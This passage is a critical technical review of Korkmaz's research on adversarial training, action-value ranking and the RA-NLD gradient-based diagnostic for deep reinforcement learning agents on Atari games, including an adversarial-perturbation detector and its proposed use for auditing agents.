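Theorem 3.3 gives a small example of how accuracy and robustness can conflict. It has two states a distance of 1 apart and two actions. The actions' true values are ε/10 and 0 in the first state, where the first action is slightly better, and 0.8 and 1 in the second, where the second action is better. Because the network is linear, getting the values right in both states determines its values on the line between them. The second action overtakes the first at a distance of ε/(2 + ε) from the first state, which is less than ε, so a permitted change can switch the action. Korkmaz then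 changes the network's values for the first state to 0.8 and 0.7. The second action now overtakes the first a third of the way along the line, so for small ε the agent is robust in both states. But it overestimates the value of the best action in the first state by a factor of 8/ε, or 160 if ε is 0.05.

The theorem shows that a linear network sometimes cannot be both exact and robust, but not that robust training must overestimate. Lowering the second action's value in the first state from 0 to −0.1 would also make the network robust, and would keep the best action's value correct. The conflict arises in a state where choosing the wrong action loses only ε/10 in value, which is 0.005 in this example.

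A second result, Theorem 3.7, concerns the SA-DDQN penalty itself. Korkmaz constructs an environment with three actions where the network can reduce its total training loss by inflating the best action's value and swapping the order of the other two. The proof, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, depends on leaving out the penalty's floor, −c. At the correct values, the penalty in each state is −1 + δ + ε√2, where δ is the second-best action's value. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, that is about −0.89. If the penalty cannot go below −0.1, it is already at its minimum, and inflating the values only adds error. The example therefore applies to Zhang and colleagues' actual method only if c or ε is fairly large. Korkmaz's 2023 paper includes the floor in the formula.

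The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Korkmaz forces the agent to take either its second-ranked or its last-ranked action in a randomly chosen fraction of states, and lets it play normally in the rest. The performance drop is the share of the score the agent loses, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a fall to the game's minimum score. The area under the curve of performance drop against the fraction of states is the average drop over all fractions.

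| Game | Second-best action, adversarial | Second-best action, standard | Worst action, adversarial | Worst action, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.247 | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.241 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the adversarially trained agent loses less by taking the action it ranks last than by taking the one it ranks second, so its ranking of these actions is wrong. The standard agent ranks them correctly, though in Freeway the difference between the two losses is within the margin of error. The consistent reversal suggests that adversarial training reorders the actions systematically, whereas Korkmaz concludes that it assigns "random values" to the actions not taken. If the ranking were random, the two losses would be about the same.

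The comparison between agents is weaker evidence. Adversarially trained agents lose more by taking the second-best action, but this could mean that their best action is further ahead of the alternatives, which is what the penalty is designed to achieve. Korkmaz also reports that these agents give their best action a higher value than standard agents do while earning similar rewards, and interprets this as overestimation. A more direct test would have compared each agent's values with the rewards it went on to collect.

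Korkmaz reports the same pattern for RADIAL and CAR-DQN. CAR-DQN's training loss has no penalty like SA-DDQN's, so Theorem 3.7 cannot explain its results. Something more general about training for robustness may be responsible, but Korkmaz doesn't identify it.

A finding in the 2026 paper may also explain the spiky gradients in the 2024 paper. Adversarial training widens the action gap, as measured after rescaling the values so that both kinds of agent can be plotted on the same graph. Since RA-NLD's gradient depends on the gap, the spikes could come from wider and more varied gaps, without any jump in the network's sensitivity to its input. Korkmaz doesn't test this inference, but plotting each state's action gap beside its gradient would show whether it is correct.

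### What Korkmaz means by "misaligned"

In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz writes that certified adversarial training is "still producing misaligned deep reinforcement learning policies", but does not define "misaligned". From the context, it means that agents trained and certified to be robust still depend on non-robust features. In 2023, Korkmaz called such agents misaligned with human perception because they fail under changes that people barely notice. In 2026, Korkmaz uses the word for action values in the wrong order, and contrasts them with brain-imaging studies in which people keep track of the value of options they don't choose.

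Korkmaz's experiments give no evidence that adversarially trained agents are misaligned in the usual AI safety sense of pursuing goals their designers did not intend. These agents have the same objective as the standard ones, a high score, and in normal play they mostly achieve it.

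## Comparing conditions, and the method's use for auditing agents

Korkmaz also uses RA-NLD to test whether a single agent's principal direction changes when its input changes. An attacker might alter the screen, or the screen might be brighter or blurrier than the images the agent trained on. Comparing pictures of G_S by eye is unreliable, so Korkmaz uses the feature correlation quotient.

### How the quotient works

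Suppose S and S′ are two sets of states with principal directions G_S and G_S′. Definition 3.5 gives the quotient as

Λ(S′, S) = (G_S′ᵀ L(S) G_S′) / (G_Sᵀ L(S) G_S)

L(S) is the matrix built from the gradients in S. The denominator is the average squared projection of those gradients on their own principal direction, and the numerator is their average squared projection on the direction from S′. A quotient of 0.42 means that the direction from S′ captures 42% as much of the sensitivity in S as the best single direction does.

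Proposition 3.6 states that the quotient lies between 0 and 1. It is a ratio of averages of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed 1 because G_S is defined as the pattern of length 1 that makes this average largest.

In the two-pixel example, S had the gradients (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), and G_S was about (0.96, 0.29). Let S′ have the gradients (0, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 0), which are the same three with the pixels swapped. Its principal direction is about (0.29, 0.96), so moving along it mostly changes the second pixel. The squared projections of the gradients in S onto this direction add up to about 3.61, compared with 8.61 for G_S, so the quotient is 3.61/8.61, or about 0.42.

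The quotient does not depend on the overall size of the gradients. If an altered input made an agent ten times as sensitive to the same pattern, the quotient would still be 1. The quotient also puts a lower limit on the angle between the two directions, because it is never smaller than the squared cosine of that angle.

Two runs of the same agent do not visit exactly the same states, because the game has some randomness. Korkmaz therefore collects two sets of states without altering anything and uses the quotient between them as a baseline. Korkmaz then runs the agent on altered images. If the quotient for this run falls below the baseline, Korkmaz attributes the difference to the alteration.

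### Attacks and ordinary image changes

The first set of experiments uses four attacks:

- Carlini–Wagner looks for a minimal perturbation, as in the 2022 paper.
- Elastic-net is the variant of Carlini–Wagner that favours changing fewer pixels.
- DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the closest point where the decision would change, and repeats.
- Nesterov momentum takes repeated gradient steps, each of which carries over part of the previous one, and computes the gradient at the point where that momentum is heading.

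The second set uses ordinary image changes from Korkmaz's 2023 paper: brightness and contrast, JPEG-style compression, a small rotation, a perspective shift that moves the corners of the image, and blur. Korkmaz calls them imperceptible based on LPIPS, a measure that compares how an image-recognition network's activations differ between the original and altered images at several layers. LPIPS averages the squared differences over the image and adds them up across the layers, giving a distance that tracks human judgements of similarity.

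By this measure, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation in Pong was the most visible change, at 0.61, compared with 0.25 for compression, 0.04 for blur and 0.01 for the perspective shift. But "imperceptible" is too strong a word for some of the settings. In Pong, the brightness and contrast change multiplied every pixel value by 1.7 and added 40, which anyone would notice if the values run from 0 to 255.

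The table gives the quotients for some of the conditions.

| Condition | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second unaltered run | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The effect of an attack depends heavily on the game. Carlini–Wagner hardly changes the principal direction in Freeway but changes it almost completely in Pong. DeepFool has the lowest quotient of the four attacks in Freeway (0.69) and BankHeist (0.17), but the highest in RoadRunner (0.54). Blur and rotation are more consistent, with quotients no higher than 0.34 in any game.

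Korkmaz concludes that ordinary changes bring out different non-robust features than attacks do. The quotients cannot establish this, because each one compares an altered run with an unaltered run, and two patterns that are both far from the unaltered one can still be the same. Calculating the quotient between two altered runs, such as the blurred run and the Carlini–Wagner run, would settle the question and needs no new data.

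### Why a quotient might fall

Pong's baseline of 0.49 means that the principal directions from two identical runs are at least 45 degrees apart. The gradients themselves must differ substantially between the runs, because a near-tie between the two largest eigenvalues could not lower the quotient this far alone. In a near-tie, the principal direction might change from run to run, but each direction would capture almost as much as the best one, so the quotient would stay close to 1. The likely reason for the difference is that a few states with very long gradients dominate the sum, and the two runs contain different ones. If so, using more than ten episodes would give a steadier result. With only ten, a picture of G_S for Pong reflects the particular games sampled as much as it reflects the agent.

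Korkmaz writes that the unaltered run has the highest quotient in every game. In Pong, compression has the same quotient, 0.4934, though Korkmaz treats it as the second highest. The two pictures also emphasise the same region, and their opposite signs are arbitrary, so compression had no measurable effect on the direction.

When the quotient does fall, there could be two causes. The altered images may change which pixels the network is sensitive to. The agent also plays differently when it sees altered images, so it reaches different states, and that alone could move its principal direction. It is not entirely clear which cause the experiments capture, because Definition 3.4 covers the states an agent encounters while acting on altered images, but Korkmaz later describes the same set as the altered images themselves.

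Korkmaz could easily isolate the effect of the altered images by taking the states from an unaltered run, altering each recorded image, and computing the gradients without letting the agent act on the altered images. Any drop in the quotient would then come from the images alone.

The compression result in Pong offers some indirect support for Korkmaz's reading. In Korkmaz's 2023 experiments, compression cut the agent's score to −19.4 and blur to −21. If the 2024 experiments used the same settings, the agent was losing nearly every point in both conditions and presumably seeing many losing positions. Only blur moved the principal direction, so losing would not be enough to move it.

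The quotient compares patterns pixel by pixel, so rotating the screen could produce a low quotient even if the agent stays sensitive to the same object, such as its paddle. In 2023, Korkmaz rotated the Pong screen by 3 degrees, which shifts pixels near the edge of an 84 × 84 grid by about two places. Rotating the second pattern back by 3 degrees before comparing would correct for this shift.

### The uses Korkmaz proposes

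Korkmaz suggests that developers run RA-NLD while designing an agent, to see how the training algorithm or network architecture affects the agent's sensitivities. The paper demonstrates this for training algorithms by comparing standard and adversarial training, but it doesn't compare architectures.

Korkmaz had compared the robustness of training methods before. *Spectral Robustness Analysis of Deep Imitation Learning*, presented at a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety, proposed another way of analysing robustness and applied it to Atari agents. It found that ordinary reinforcement learning agents were more robust than agents trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function by observing a competent player.

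If the picture shows that the agent depends on an irrelevant detail, a developer could also change how the game presents its states so that the detail no longer matters, then retrain the agent. This is perhaps the most useful of the proposals, because it would fix the problem as well as identify it, but Korkmaz does not try it.

The paper's data give little support to Korkmaz's claim that RA-NLD can help to detect which type of attack is in use. The claim rests on the quotient differing between attacks, but in RoadRunner, DeepFool and elastic-net have quotients of 0.54 and 0.53, a difference well within the reported margins of error. In BankHeist, elastic-net and a change in brightness and contrast both have a quotient of 0.31, so the quotient alone could not be used to distinguish that attack from an ordinary change in display settings. A classifier trained on the full pictures might do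 better, because they contain more information than one number, but nobody has shown that it would.

Finally, Korkmaz suggests that deployed agents could use the method to monitor their own decisions and vulnerabilities in real time. The paper doesn't test this, and the method is poorly suited to it. RA-NLD adds up gradients over whole episodes, so one tampered frame among thousands would usually leave the principal direction almost unchanged.

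The impact statement is more ambitious than any of these proposals. In it, Korkmaz cites the risks of large language models and self-driving cars, and the regulation then being developed in the United States and Europe, and presents the paper as supplying "the necessary diagnostic tools" for understanding AI systems. She also describes the spikier sensitivity of certified agents as a problem for the safety guarantees of adversarial training, and urges developers to understand such problems before they deploy agents. That recommendation is sensible whether or not RA-NLD is the right tool, but the evidence for RA-NLD comes from four Atari games.

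### A detector for single observations

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) describes a better candidate for real-time monitoring, a detector that judges each observation separately. Like RA-NLD, it uses the gradient of the cross-entropy J for the agent's preferred action. It takes a small step along the signs of this gradient and compares the value of J there with a linear extrapolation. The difference measures how J curves near the observation.

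The reasoning is that an attacker searches for a nearby image on which the network prefers a wrong action, and stops when small adjustments no longer help. At that point J cannot curve steeply downwards, or another small step would have improved the attack. This restriction doesn't apply to ordinary images, because training changes the network's weights, not the images. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this for an attacker who reaches a local optimum. Real attacks do not always reach one, but the measured curvature differed as predicted for all six attacks they tried.

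To calibrate the detector, they record the average and spread of this measure over an unaltered run, then flag any observation too far from the average. They chose the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary observations would be flagged. With that cut-off, the detector caught at least 99.4% of fast-gradient-sign perturbations in each of seven games, and between 71% and 99% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations. Each check requires computing one gradient and evaluating the policy twice.

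They also tested the detector against an attacker who knows about it and adds its measure to the quantity being minimised. Detection of Carlini–Wagner perturbations then fell from 85% to 71% in Pong and from 72% to 38% in Seaquest, while the damage from the attack fell by at most a tenth. An attacker who can make dozens of attempts in an episode may tolerate a 38% detection rate, though an operator who shuts the agent down at the first alarm would still stop the attack early. That operator would also face about ten false alarms per thousand ordinary frames.

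The detector can alert an operator that someone has probably tampered with a frame, and RA-NLD shows where the agent is weak, but neither does both.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor using RA-NLD would need the network's gradients, which a developer can compute easily but an outsider usually cannot. With access only to the network's outputs, the auditor would have to estimate each gradient by changing the inputs one at a time, which takes more than 28,000 queries per state for a Pong agent that sees four frames. The outputs would also have to include the action values, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the chosen move.

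The auditor would then need enough unaltered runs to know how much the principal direction varies on its own. Two runs might be enough in Freeway, where the baseline is 0.99, but clearly not in Pong.

Korkmaz doesn't say how far below the baseline a quotient must fall to cause concern. An auditor could borrow the detector's approach and flag any quotient more than, say, two margins of error below the baseline. In Pong the margin is 0.039, which puts the cut-off at about 0.42. Compression (0.49) and the perspective shift (0.43) would both pass. Yet in Korkmaz's 2023 experiments these changes lowered the agent's score to −19.4 and −20.9. If the settings were the same, the auditor would have cleared an agent that was losing almost every point.

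The most serious obstacle to using the quotient in an audit is that it measures whether the sensitive pattern has moved, and an agent can fail badly while the pattern stays where it is. The 2023 results cannot show whether the quotient is related to lost reward, because Korkmaz made each change strong enough to ruin the standard agent's score. To find out, Korkmaz would have to vary the strength of each change and plot the quotient against the lost reward.

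Researchers in other settings have measured harm more directly. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that predict the path a car should take through an intersection. All three were almost equally accurate on unaltered data. Under the stronger of two attacks, the end point of the predicted path was off by up to about 8 metres. The predictions did not steer the test car, so the experiment can't show whether it would have crashed. Still, an error in metres is more meaningful to a safety engineer than a quotient of 0.28.

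An auditor would also want proof that the method finds known weaknesses. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) offer a model for this in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, although they use "diagnosis" in a different sense. For them, it means working out from a record of an agent's run which of its actions failed to have their normal effect, as when a motor sticks. They recorded thousands of runs with planted faults in seven environments, including Pong, so anyone can check a proposed diagnosis against the right answer. A similar test of RA-NLD would be to train an agent to depend on a particular patch of the screen and check whether G_S highlights that patch.

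No code for RA-NLD appears to be public, and no other research group appears to have used the method or replicated its results.
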